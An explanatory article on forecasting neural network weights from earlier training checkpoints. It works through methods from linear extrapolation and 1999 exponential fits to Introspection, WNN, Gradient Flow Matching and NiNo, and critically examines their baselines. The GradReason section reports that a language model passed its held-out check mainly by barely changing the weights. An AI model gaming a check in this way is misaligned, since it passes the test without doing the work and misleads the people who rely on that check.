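# Predicting a Neural Network's Future Weights from Earlier Checkpoints

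## What it means to predict a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and changes them slightly, over thousands or millions of steps, until the network's outputs are good enough. Weight prediction tries to skip some of those steps. A rule or a second model estimates what the weights would have become later in training, and the engineer replaces the current weights with that estimate.

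The practical motive for predicting a network's weights is to make training cheaper. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the steps of a run have to happen in order, and a long run ties up expensive hardware for days or months. Prediction is also of scientific interest, because if a small predictor can reproduce the end of a run from its beginning, then much of the computation in between was redundant, and it would be good to know how much. Researchers have tried this since at least 1990, with methods ranging from extending a straight line through past values to generative models trained on large collections of saved networks.

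### Weights, loss and the training trajectory

Training uses examples with correct answers. The network computes an output for each example, and a formula turns the gap between output and answer into a single number, the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimiser is the rule that uses gradients to change the weights. The simplest optimiser multiplies each slope by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, a larger learning rate changes each weight more.

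A network with a single weight w might have the loss (w − 0.18)², which is lowest at w = 0.18. The slope of the loss is 2(w − 0.18). At w = 0.10 the slope is −0.16, so with a learning rate of 0.25 the optimiser adds 0.04, which brings the weight to 0.14. The next steps add 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, bringing the weight to 0.16, 0.17 and 0.175. Each step covers half of the remaining distance to 0.18.

Real training follows the same procedure with far more weights (the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has 124 million) and much noisier gradients. Computing the loss over all the data at every step would be slow, so each step uses a small batch of examples, and the gradient varies with the examples chosen. An epoch is one full pass over the data. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, it takes 20 steps. Applying the rule above to batches is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).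 Practitioners also use more elaborate optimisers, such as Adam, which sets the size of each weight's step using running averages of that weight's recent gradients and of their squares. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly. When a weight predictor occasionally interrupts training, the ordinary optimiser that runs between interruptions is called the base optimiser.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one training step. It is a point in weight space, where each point is one complete setting of the weights. The training trajectory is the sequence of points that a run passes through. Most runs save only a few of these points and keep no record of the weights in between, which is why *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes a set of stored checkpoints as a *sampled* trajectory.

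### The forecasting problem

Write θ(t) for the full list of weights at time t. Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, state the problem in essentially this form:

θ̂(t+k) = θ(t) + f( θ(t), θ(t−1), θ(t−2), … )

The hat marks an estimate. The number k is the horizon, or how far ahead we predict. The function f is the weight predictor, which outputs a change to add to the current weights. The predictor may be a two-line formula or a network with its own weights. A network predictor must first be trained on the trajectories of other networks, in a stage called meta-training.

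The unit of time in this formula is usually more than one optimiser step. Knyazev and colleagues space their checkpoints 200 steps apart and supply five of them, so their predictor runs once every 1,000 steps. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) uses a unit of one epoch for image classifiers and 1,000 steps for Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. A horizon of five in that study therefore means five epochs for the image classifiers and 5,000 steps for Pythia. Comparing horizons from different papers requires converting them to a common unit.

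In nowcasting, the predictor estimates the weights a short way ahead, the network adopts them, and the base optimiser then resumes training. This further training may correct small errors in the prediction. A system that outputs a finished network in one step has no later training to correct its errors.

The formula above uses past weights as input, but other inputs are possible. In *Introspection* (2017), a small network forecasts each weight from that weight's own earlier values. G.pt, a generative model from 2022, takes one earlier checkpoint and a target loss, so the user requests weights that reach a certain loss rather than the weights at a certain training step. Other generators turn random noise into weights that resemble those of trained networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups these generators with hypernetworks, which output the weights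 of another network, often from a description of a task or an architecture. Learned optimisers are trained networks that replace the hand-written update formula, taking the current gradient and producing one step.

These inputs suit different goals. A learned optimiser still needs a fresh gradient at every step, and computing gradients takes most of the work, so it can save computation only by making more progress per step. A forecaster that works from past weights needs no gradients for the steps it skips. A generator that starts from noise has no particular run to forecast, so it can output an excellent network that no actual training trajectory would have passed through.

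### A straight line, worked by hand

Linear extrapolation is the simplest useful f, and one can do it on paper. Suppose a weight has these values at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The least-squares line is the one that makes the sum of squared vertical gaps to the five points as small as possible. It passes through the average point, which is checkpoint 3 and value 0.132. For its slope, multiply each value by its checkpoint's distance from the middle (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and add up: −0.20 − 0.12 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.15. Divide by the sum of the squared distances, 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The slope is 0.015 per checkpoint. The tenth checkpoint lies seven places beyond the middle, so the prediction is

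0.132 + 7 × 0.015 = 0.237.

Knyazev and colleagues call this rule Linefit and use it as a baseline. It fits a separate line to each weight's values and extends that line to twice the number of checkpoints supplied, so it predicts the tenth value from the first five.

Suppose the weight is levelling off at 0.18. The prediction then overshoots by 0.057, almost a third of the true value. The line gets the direction right, but it moves the weight by 0.077 from its last position when the weight had only 0.020 left to move. Leaving the weight at 0.16 would have been more accurate, and any forecaster ought to beat that baseline of no change.

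Using fewer points makes the rule quicker to notice a slowdown and also more fragile. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in which a program checks a language model's answers, uses only two checkpoints, t₀ and t₁:

W(t′) = W(t₀) + β ( W(t₁) − W(t₀) ), where β = (t′ − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

With checkpoints 1 and 5 from the table, β is 2.25 and the forecast for the tenth checkpoint is 0.235. With checkpoints 4 and 5, β is 6 and the forecast is 0.21, which is closer to 0.18. But an error of 0.005 in the fifth value would shift the second forecast by 0.03, compared with 0.008 for the five-point fit. The same study attributes the failure of its longest extrapolations to this amplification of errors in the slope.

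Fitting a curve to allow for the slowdown can extend a small fluctuation into a lasting change of direction. For example, a parabola through the last three values in the table predicts 0.06 for the tenth checkpoint, lower than the weight has been at any point. McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, tried a linear and a quadratic rule on two language models and found the quadratic one more erratic at long horizons.

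### A levelling-off curve from 1999

A better-chosen curve can do much more, at least where training is smooth. In the one-weight example above, the distance to 0.18 halved at every step, and a weight that behaves like this follows an exponential curve. Kamarthi and Pittner (1999), in *Accelerating neural network training using weight extrapolations*, built an early ancestor of today's weight predictors on that observation. They fitted to each weight the function

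f(x) = a − b·e^(−cx),

where x is the epoch, a is the level that the weight approaches, b is the starting gap and c is the speed of approach. The fit needs only a straight line, because the logarithm of the gap between successive values falls by c each epoch. Linear regression gives c, and b and a follow from it. Applied to 0.10, 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.175, this recipe finds the level 0.18 and predicts 0.1798 for the tenth value, which is exact to four decimals. A least-squares line through the same five values predicts 0.275.

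Kamarthi and Pittner's method waits until every weight in the network has moved in one direction, with ever smaller steps, for at least eight epochs. Then it jumps 560 epochs ahead. After each jump it doubles both the waiting period and the length of the next jump. It never jumps all the way to the predicted final level a, because they feared overshooting the minimum. The values in the hand-worked table would never trigger a jump, because their increments (0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01) do not shrink steadily. With batch noise and many millions of weights, it is hard to imagine every weight meeting the condition at once, and this is probably the method's main limit today.

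They also proved that if the loss is a sum of separate parabolas, one per weight, every weight follows its exponential exactly and the method speeds up training by a factor between 25 and 71. In their experiments, the method cut the number of epochs by a factor of just under 4 at best. Unlike in the proof's idealised case, the weights in a real network interact.

Kamarthi and Pittner's 1999 paper cites two papers from 1990, one by Cho and Kim and one by Dewan and Sontag, that already alternated training with extrapolation. McEntire mistakenly describes the 1999 method as a Taylor series extrapolation of the weights. Kamarthi and Pittner use the Taylor series only to motivate the idealised loss.

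### Permutation symmetry

So far each weight has had its own history, and its position in the network matters only once a predictor uses more than one training run.

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, the units between input and output. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result by zero, and multiplies what is left by its outgoing weight. The output is the sum:

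output = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x)

Let network A have w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both outgoing weights equal to 1. The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network computes the absolute value of x. For example, 3 and −3 both give 3. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. It also computes the absolute value, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes both incoming weights zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input instead of the absolute value.

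This is called permutation symmetry. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out the symmetry for a layer of any width. The number of equivalent orderings grows factorially with the number of neurons, and ten neurons already allow 3,628,800. Networks can have other symmetries too. In the network above, doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged.

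The symmetry does little harm to a forecaster that works within one run, because neurons do not swap places from one checkpoint to the next. It causes more trouble when a forecaster is meta-trained on many runs. Suppose half of the example runs end at network A and half at network B, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups. A predictor that minimises average squared error will then output the average of A and B, which is the useless network.

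One remedy is to line the neurons up first. Git Re-Basin, a method for merging trained models, reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much bigger drop in performance after such merging than the method's inventors had reported. How severe the problem is also depends on the network's design. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), the missing connections in sparse networks and certain shortcut connections between layers already break the symmetry among hidden neurons.

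### Low-rank changes, LoRA and diffusion models

Two further ideas reduce how much a predictor has to predict. Both rely on rank, a term used here in two senses that are easy to confuse.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an efficient way to adapt a large trained model. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA for it needs two matrices, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with 65,536 entries in total. That is 1/256 as many, so a system that generates weights has far fewer numbers to produce. The two thin matrices have their own redundancy, though, because many different pairs give the same product.

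Singular value decomposition splits any table of numbers into a sum of layers, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each layer is one fixed pattern multiplied by an amount that varies from row to row. For training, each row of the table holds one checkpoint's change from the starting weights. Keeping only the strongest layer gives a rank-1 approximation. If two weights have changed by (2, 1), then (4, 2), then (6, 3), one layer fits exactly because the changes are one, two and three times (2, 1). If the last pair were (6, 4), no single direction would fit exactly, and the strongest layer would use the direction with the smallest total squared error.

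Rank in this second sense describes how the weights move over time. A trajectory can have rank 1 even if its fixed direction is a matrix whose rank is too high for a small LoRA to store. The weights may also speed up, stall or reverse along that direction. But rank 1 reduces the forecasting problem from millions of numbers to one, the weights' position along the direction, or to one per weight matrix if the analyst treats the matrices separately.

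Diffusion models are generative models best known for making images. Training adds varying amounts of random noise to real examples and teaches a network to remove it. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The examples can be saved weights instead of images. Since a diffusion model draws one sample at a time, it can in principle produce network A or network B instead of the useless average of the two.

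### Three standards of success

Wang and colleagues judge a forecast in the natural way, by comparing it with the weights that training would have produced. One of their measures is the cosine between the predicted change and the actual one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. They concentrate on direction because the predicted size of the change depends heavily on the horizon and the state of the optimiser. The straight-line forecast that overshot 0.18 and reached 0.237 would pass a test of direction but fail a test of distance. Distance can also mislead, since networks A and B compute the same thing despite being 2.83 apart in weight space.

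Someone who only wants a good network will care more about its performance. McEntire loads the predicted weights and measures the loss on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. Under the strict test, a prediction passes if its loss is lower than the current weights' loss. On the 124-million-weight GPT-2, during the calmest phases of training, linear extrapolation passed 24% of the time when predicting five steps ahead and 6% at 25 steps. A looser test accepts any loss within 5% of the current one, and linear extrapolation passed it 99% of the time at five steps. That result is not impressive, because a predictor that leaves the weights unchanged would pass 100% of the time.

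A predicted model can perform as well as the fully trained one even when their weights differ. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the weight changes from the first 15% of a reinforcement-learning run, discarded all but the rank-1 part, and extended that part in a straight line. The predicted model solved 71.6% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark, against 71.5% for the fully trained one.

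The remaining standard is total compute, which is the one most often measured only in part. Knyazev and colleagues tune the base optimiser for each task to make the comparison fair, then count how many fewer steps it needs to reach a target. But their meta-training first required 1,000 small networks and about 1.6 million saved checkpoints. Whether the method saves compute overall depends on how many later runs use the trained predictor. Making and checking the predictions also takes compute.

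Kamarthi and Pittner reported on all of these. One of their larger savings came on the XOR problem, a toy task in which a network with three hidden neurons learns to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Extrapolation cut training by 71%, from 16,718 epochs to 4,886, and computing time by 62%, from 2.6 seconds to 1.0. The final error was about the same, and the final weights were only 0.27 from those of the ordinary run. On the harder task of telling two interlocking spirals apart, extrapolation saved about two thirds in one set-up and 14% in another with a different output layer and learning rate. In one of the XOR runs, a jump made the error worse. Ordinary training then recovered, but the final weights were 0.77 from where they would have been without the jumps.

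## Forecasting each weight from its own history: Introspection and the Weight Nowcaster Network

Kamarthi and Pittner chose their exponential curve by hand. Later work instead had a small neural network learn the curve from recorded training runs. The simplest design forecasts each weight separately, using only that weight's past values. It needs no information about the layout of the network being trained, so it can handle a network of any size. Permutation symmetry is not a problem either, since reordering the neurons only reorders the forecasts.

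### Introspection

The current line of work starts with *Introspection*, by Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues. They first looked at how weights move during training in several small image classifiers. Most hardly changed, and the few that changed a lot tended to keep rising or keep falling.

The predictor takes a weight's values at steps 0, 0.4t, 0.7t and t, where t is the current step, and estimates its value at step 2t. It has a single hidden layer of 40 neurons and 241 parameters in total. At step 10,000, for example, it uses the values from steps 0, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 to predict the value at step 20,000, so how far ahead it predicts grows as training continues. Predicting the value at 2.2t gave slightly better peak accuracy, but 2t gave more consistent results.

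All the training data, about 0.8 million weight histories, came from one network trained to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network has only about 551,000 weights, so some weights must have supplied more than one history, with different values of t.

Most weights barely move, so a random sample would consist mainly of flat histories. Sinha and colleagues tried to correct for this by ranking the histories by how much the weight had varied. They took half of the training data from the top half of the ranking, a quarter from the next quarter and a quarter from the rest. If those fractions refer to the number of histories, each group is sampled in proportion to its size, and the moving weights get no preference. The procedure favours moving weights only if the fractions refer to the amount of movement, which may be what the researchers meant.

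The predictor's average error on held-out histories was 0.0034. This number is hard to judge without the error from forecasting no change, which would also be small when most weights stay the same. Sinha and colleagues provided better evidence by applying the predictor, without retraining it, to networks outside its training data. At a few chosen steps, they replaced every weight with its forecast and then resumed ordinary training.

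| Network and data | Target accuracy | Ordinary steps | Steps with jumps | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.11% | 6,000 | 3,500 | 42% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), MNIST | 98.65% | 6,500 | 4,200 | 35% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 40,000 | about 28,000 | 30% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 72% (top-5) | 196,000 | 179,000 | 9% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet is far larger. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. It is impressive that a predictor fitted to one digit classifier helped at all on the other three kinds of network. The LSTM even uses different activation functions, the formulas that neurons apply to their summed inputs.

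The CIFAR-10 saving held for four different schedules of two or three jumps, but it was much smaller than perfect forecasts over the same horizon would give. One perfect jump from step 12,000 would land at step 24,000 and save 12,000 steps, as many as two or three real jumps saved together.

The comparison itself is also somewhat doubtful. The CIFAR-10 run lasted 40,000 batches of 128 images, or about 102 epochs, but its learning rate was scheduled to drop only after 350 epochs. The rate therefore stayed at its initial value of 0.1 throughout. At a high learning rate, batch noise keeps the weights fluctuating, and lowering the rate usually raises accuracy. An ordinary run with a better schedule might have reached 85.7% sooner too.

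The predictor helped less with AlexNet, and jumps very early in that run tended to make the final result worse. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the predictor was too simple and its training data too narrow. In an unfinished run on Inception v1, another ImageNet network, jumps seemed to save more training steps: accuracy reached 68.40% after 852,000 steps, compared with about 1.5 million without jumps. Early jumps again raised accuracy quickly, but the gain did not last.

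Making the predictions also takes time, so comparing runs by number of steps can overstate the benefit. On another MNIST network, 20,000 steps with jumps gave 98.22% accuracy, against 97.22% for 20,000 ordinary steps. But ordinary training reached 97.92% when given the same 251 seconds, which reduced the advantage from 1.0 percentage point to 0.3. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the predictions took a negligible share of the time.

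### Why accuracy dips after a jump

On several networks, accuracy fell immediately after a jump and recovered within a few steps of SGD. Sinha and colleagues attribute the dip to forecasting each weight independently. A neuron adds up many weighted inputs, and training keeps those weights adjusted to one another, so separate forecasts can each be nearly right and still produce the wrong sum.

Each neuron in the last layer of the MNIST network that supplied the training data has 1,024 inputs. If every input equals 1 and every forecast weight is wrong by 0.0034, errors with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift the neuron's weighted sum by about 0.11. If the errors all have the same sign, the sum shifts by about 3.5, which can easily change the network's answer. Overshooting comes close to the second case, because training had been moving those weights together to change that sum.

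This also explains the quick recovery. The next few gradients push all 1,024 weights in the direction that corrects the total, and each weight needs to move only 0.0034.

### Introspection against a straight line

Sinha and colleagues tried simpler rules on one of the MNIST networks. A straight line fitted to each weight's past values brought no significant improvement. They could extend the line only to about 1.1 times the current step, because training diverged after two or three longer jumps. This is unsurprising, since a line from the starting value through the current one, extended to 2t, doubles the distance the weight has moved since training began. It would predict 0.25 for the weight in the earlier example, which rose from 0.10 to 0.175 on its way to 0.18.

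A quadratic curve reached 99.19% accuracy, close to the learned predictor's 99.21%. But finding a workable jump length took considerable experimentation, and some jumps damaged the network so badly that training never recovered. On CIFAR-10, the quadratic curve saved no training steps. Ordinary training peaked at 85.29% accuracy at step 26,500 of 30,000. The learned predictor reached the same accuracy at step 21,200 and the quadratic curve at step 27,000.

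The most informative baseline was the predictor without its nonlinearity, the operation in each hidden neuron that replaces negative values with zero. This linear version outputs a weighted sum of the four past values plus a constant. Straight-line extrapolation is one such sum, but training can produce other coefficients, such as ones that extend a trend by a tenth of its length. The linear version did somewhat better than ordinary SGD but worse than the full predictor.

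So Introspection learned more than a straight line. Part of its advantage comes from learning how far to extend a trend, and the rest from treating differently shaped histories differently. The linear version was tested on only one small network, so I would not put a number on either part. Replacing the forecasts with random noise brought no significant gain, so the benefit does not come merely from disturbing the weights.

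### The Weight Nowcaster Network

*Learning to Boost Training by Periodic Nowcasting Near Future Weights* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2023) also forecasts each weight separately, but over a shorter horizon. In each cycle, the base optimiser trains for five epochs, the Weight Nowcaster Network (WNN) uses that history to predict the weights five epochs later, and training resumes from the prediction. At epoch 50, Introspection would predict the weights 50 epochs ahead, whereas WNN would still predict only five ahead. The shorter jump leaves less room for error, but even with perfect forecasts, it lets training skip only half of the epochs.

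The other main change is in how the weights are scaled. Introspection multiplies every weight by 1,000, whereas WNN rescales each weight's recent values by the range they cover. A sequence that climbs evenly from 1 to 7 then looks the same as one that climbs from 0.1 to 0.7, as *Learning from Oblivion* (2026) illustrates. WNN can therefore apply one rule to large and small weights, but its input no longer shows how large a weight is. *Learning from Oblivion* presents a related network that estimates past weights instead of future ones, and it drops the rescaling because small values may indicate an unimportant weight or an early stage of training.

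WNN is larger than Introspection, with about 5,000 parameters, and its training data are far more varied. Jang and colleagues' conference slides list six families of image classifiers, trained with Adam on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The data cover 30,000 epochs and about 18 billion weight values. WNN forecasts separately for each type of mathematical operation in the network, and it outputs a change to add to the current weight.

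Jang and colleagues report that WNN significantly reduced actual training time, including on tasks absent from its own training data, and that training WNN itself added little time. On a small CIFAR-10 network, they compared WNN with a linear fit, several other curves and other acceleration methods. Knyazev and colleagues later compared WNN, linear fits and their own graph-based predictor.

### Farcasting over long horizons

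Shou, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, went in the opposite direction, with a simpler predictor and a much longer horizon. They call this "farcasting". Their predictor, LFD-2, uses only a weight's starting value w₀ and its latest value wₙ. For each future step i it computes

ŵᵢ = aᵢ·w₀ + bᵢ·wₙ + cᵢ

with the same three coefficients for every weight in the network. Forecasting 90 steps therefore takes only 270 adjustable numbers. Setting a to −1, b to 2 and c to 0 extends the line from w₀ through wₙ by its own length, while 0, 1 and 0 leave the weight unchanged. LFD-2 is thus a linear rule that learns from recorded runs how far to extend the trend. During meta-training, a small penalty also discourages it from predicting steps larger than the first real one.

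One test used a convolutional network with 1.2 million weights, trained on MNIST. Shou and colleagues trained the predictor on five runs and tested it on three others, where it forecast 90 recorded steps from the first 11. The other test used DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million weights, but only one run of 60 updates. The predictor learned from the first half of the run, then used the first five updates of the second half to forecast the next 25.

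The most useful baseline is a rule that uses only each weight's latest value. On the convolutional network, at the longest horizon, this rule had a mean squared error of 1.68 × 10⁻⁴. LFD-2, which also uses each weight's starting value and so the direction it has moved, had an error of 1.60 × 10⁻⁴, only 5% lower. On a toy regression problem with three weights and no batch noise, adding the starting value reduced the error by 98%. Past direction seems to predict future weights very well when training is smooth, but poorly at long horizons in a real network, at least when every weight shares the same coefficients.

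On DistilBERT, LFD-2's error at the last step was about a third of the latest-weight rule's and less than a fiftieth of Introspection's. But at each of the three earlier checkpoints that Shou and colleagues report, at least one other one-layer rule was more accurate than LFD-2. In these two tests, they measured only the distance between predicted and real weights, so the accuracy of the predicted networks and any saving in training time are unknown.

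### Gradient Flow Matching

Predicted weights can have a low error and still give a useless network, as a second study from the same group shows. In *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Shou, Ding and Gao (2025) tried to predict a network's final weights from its first few epochs of training. Their predictor takes all the weights together, along with the time, and outputs a direction to move them in. It starts from the last observed weights, moves them a little in that direction, computes a new direction, and repeats until it reaches the end of the run.

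The predictor is meta-trained on complete runs. Its target is the actual change in weights from one checkpoint to the next during the early part of a run, and the straight displacement from the last observed weights to the final ones for the rest. The loss also penalizes any gap between the predicted endpoint and the true one.

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Shou, Ding and Gao recorded 100 runs of convolutional networks and 100 of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used 60 of each for meta-training and 40 for testing. The input was the starting weights and the weights after each of the first four epochs, and the target was epoch 199. They then measured the loss of the predicted networks:

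| Predictor | Loss, convolutional networks | Loss, Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 2.369 | 2.225 |
| LFD-2 | 2.381 | 2.226 |
| WNN | 3.605 | not run (memory) |
| Gradient Flow Matching | 3.369 | 1.117 |

A classifier that always gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. Every forecast for the convolutional networks had a higher loss than that. WNN had the smallest weight error of all the methods on these networks, but its predicted networks were still among the worst. It was forecasting 195 epochs ahead, though, far beyond the five for which Jang and colleagues designed it.

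On Transformers, Gradient Flow Matching had half the loss of LFD-2 and was the only method whose loss was well below that of uniform guessing, but it needed a very large predictor. By Shou, Ding and Gao's size formula, a predictor for the study's 924,554 Transformer weights has about 118 million weights of its own, or 128 for each weight it forecasts.

Two of their baselines are linear, LFD-2 and DLinear, the latter a method from time-series forecasting. On the convolutional networks, LFD-2 beat Gradient Flow Matching, while DLinear's loss reached 309. Shou, Ding and Gao also compared the methods on a toy problem, in which each run fits a slope and an intercept to noisy data. With SGD, DLinear had an error of 0.023, against 0.021 for Gradient Flow Matching. With Adam, the errors were 0.517 and 0.020. The gap with Adam may not show a benefit from learning more than a line, because Gradient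 Flow Matching may simply have learned where all the runs end. It did almost as well with Adam (0.025) when it saw only the starting weights. The correct slopes all lie close to 2 and the intercepts close to 1, with a variance of 0.01, so a fixed forecast of 2 and 1 would have scored about as well.

### GradReason: a language model writes the predictor

All the predictors so far are fixed before the run begins. In *GradReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language model instead wrote the predictor during the run and revised it every ten epochs. The model, either Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, could analyse the last ten weight snapshots, the average gradients of recent epochs, the optimiser's internal state and the validation history. It then submitted a short Python program to compute new weights, along with a plan for which of the next ten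 epochs the program should replace.

Each replacement takes the place of one epoch, so the forecast horizon is short. If a replacement lowers accuracy on 5,000 held-out images by more than 0.3 percentage points or raises the loss on them by more than 1%, training returns to the previous weights and runs an ordinary epoch. The experiments trained three image classifiers (ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, which has 5.4 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The standard training length was 80 epochs.

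Over 12 runs, Opus used 32.8% fewer ordinary epochs than the standard recipe and lost 0.31 percentage points of accuracy. But it hardly extrapolated, since 284 of its 301 accepted updates were averages of recent snapshots, some with a little of the recent drift added. In one run, the current weights scored 84.28% on the held-out images. Extending the latest movement by one epoch reduced accuracy to 48.22%, while averaging the last five snapshots raised it to 88.66%.

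Batch noise explains the difference. Early in that run, the average gradients of successive epochs pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of about 0.03. Most of an epoch's movement was noise, which a straight line through the last two snapshots extends along with the trend, while an average cancels much of it.

To measure how much the choice of update mattered, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues built two fixed rules that used the same held-out check. The first could only extend the last epoch's movement by half or all of its length, an idea taken from McEntire. This rule saved 5.4% of the epochs, and the check rejected 70 of its 92 attempts. The rule succeeded only in the last ten epochs, when the learning rate was close to zero and the extrapolation barely moved the weights. The second rule could also average snapshots, and it saved 25.0%. With so few runs, its results were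 statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus.

Averaging also does little to forecast later weights. In the run that the study follows most closely, accuracy jumped after each average, but the gain disappeared after the next ordinary epoch at a high learning rate, and the run continued along the same accuracy curve as the standard recipe. Claude Sonnet 5, tested in the same way, found a solution that forecasts even less. Of its accepted updates, 87% moved the weights less than 5% as far as an ordinary epoch does, because barely changing the weights is an easy way to pass this test, as it is with McEntire's looser test.

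The study also compares Opus with the standard recipe run for fewer epochs, with a learning rate that falls to zero by the end of the shorter run. Most work on weight prediction lacks this baseline. At the same number of ordinary epochs, Opus was 0.18 percentage points more accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The shorter run would therefore have done about as well. It would also have finished sooner, because training paused while Opus worked, and runs with Opus took 39% longer than the full 80 epochs.

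## Forecasting connected neurons together: NiNo

Introspection and the Weight Nowcaster Network forecast each weight separately, although the best value for one weight depends on the others. NiNo (neuron interaction and nowcasting), which Knyazev and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, also uses the surrounding weights to forecast each one. Like the Weight Nowcaster Network, it combines ordinary training with periodic jumps.

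### The network as a graph

NiNo treats the network in training as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. A layer with three inputs and two outputs becomes five nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries the weight's values at the last five checkpoints, which are 200 steps apart. NiNo uses these values but no gradients. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small filter, so its edge carries all the filter's values.

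Before forecasting, NiNo rescales each layer's weights by subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a layer with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, a weight's history of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16 becomes 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.2. Unlike the Weight Nowcaster Network's per-weight scaling, this keeps a tiny fluctuation distinguishable from a large trend. When Knyazev and colleagues instead scaled each weight by its own range, NiNo's average saving in training steps fell from 48.9% to about 38%.

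Each node also receives eight numbers computed from the wiring of the graph, which are similar for neurons in the same layer. Each edge has a label for its type of connection. A graph neural network, a kind of network that passes information along the edges of a graph, then processes all of this in three layers. In each layer:

1. Every edge produces a message from its own data and the two neurons it joins.
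2. Every neuron averages the messages that reach it and updates its own data.
3. Every edge updates its data using the two neurons at its ends.

After three rounds, the forecast for a weight can depend on weights about three connections away. The order of the terms does not affect an average, so reordering the neurons reorders the forecasts without changing their values. The same predictor can also process graphs of any size.

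### Why attention heads need a special graph

Attention layers make a transformer's graph more complicated. In these layers, three weight matrices compute a query, a key and a value for each position in a text. The dot product of one position's query and another's key gives a score that determines how much the first position draws on the second's value. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own group of neurons, and a fourth matrix combines their results.

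Suppose a layer has two heads with two neurons each, the query is (1, 2, 3, 4) and the key is (5, 6, 7, 8). The first head's score is 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and the second's is 3×7 + 4×8 = 53. Swapping the first two neurons leaves both scores unchanged. Swapping the second and third neurons, which belong to different heads, changes the scores to 26 and 44, so the layer's output changes. Permutation symmetry therefore holds within a head but not between individual neurons of different heads.

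Earlier graphs of Transformers ignored this boundary. They also put the query, key and value weights on the same edge, which treated any reordering of neurons as affecting all three alike. But the query and key neurons can be reordered together while the value neurons stay in place, because the attention score is a single number that does not depend on the order of the query and key neurons. Knyazev and colleagues added a node for each head and gave the three kinds of weight separate edges.

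They checked the new graph on a small attention layer by shuffling its neurons in 1,000 random ways, about half of which changed the layer's output. They ran each shuffled version through an untrained graph network, then used a simple classifier to identify which shuffles had changed the output. The classifier did this well with the new graph but not with the old one.

The correction also affects training. On one language task, NiNo saved 48.9% of the steps with the new graph, compared with 12.8% with the old one. The two versions also differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, in either direction, on the image classifiers, which have no attention heads. Differences of a few points between methods on a single task may therefore mean little.

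### Forty forecasts and a shrinking horizon

For each weight, NiNo predicts the change at each of the next 40 points. With points 200 steps apart, the last forecast is 8,000 steps ahead. NiNo computes all 40 forecasts directly, because feeding each one into the next would let errors build up. Meta-training minimises the average absolute error over all 40. This error doesn't account for how well the predicted network performs, so NiNo learns to coordinate neighbouring weights only as far as this improves the individual forecasts.

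Every 1,000 steps, the training program picks one of the 40 forecasts and jumps to it. Weights change quickly at first and slowly later, so the horizon shrinks according to

k ≈ K · ((T − t) / T)^p

where K is 40, t is the current step, T is the planned length of the run and p controls how fast the horizon shrinks. With p = 2 and a run of 10,000 steps, the first jump aims about 32 points ahead, or 6,400 steps. At step 5,000, the horizon is 2,000 steps, and at step 8,000 it is about 320. Keeping the horizon at 40 throughout reduced the average saving from 48.9% to 40.8%.

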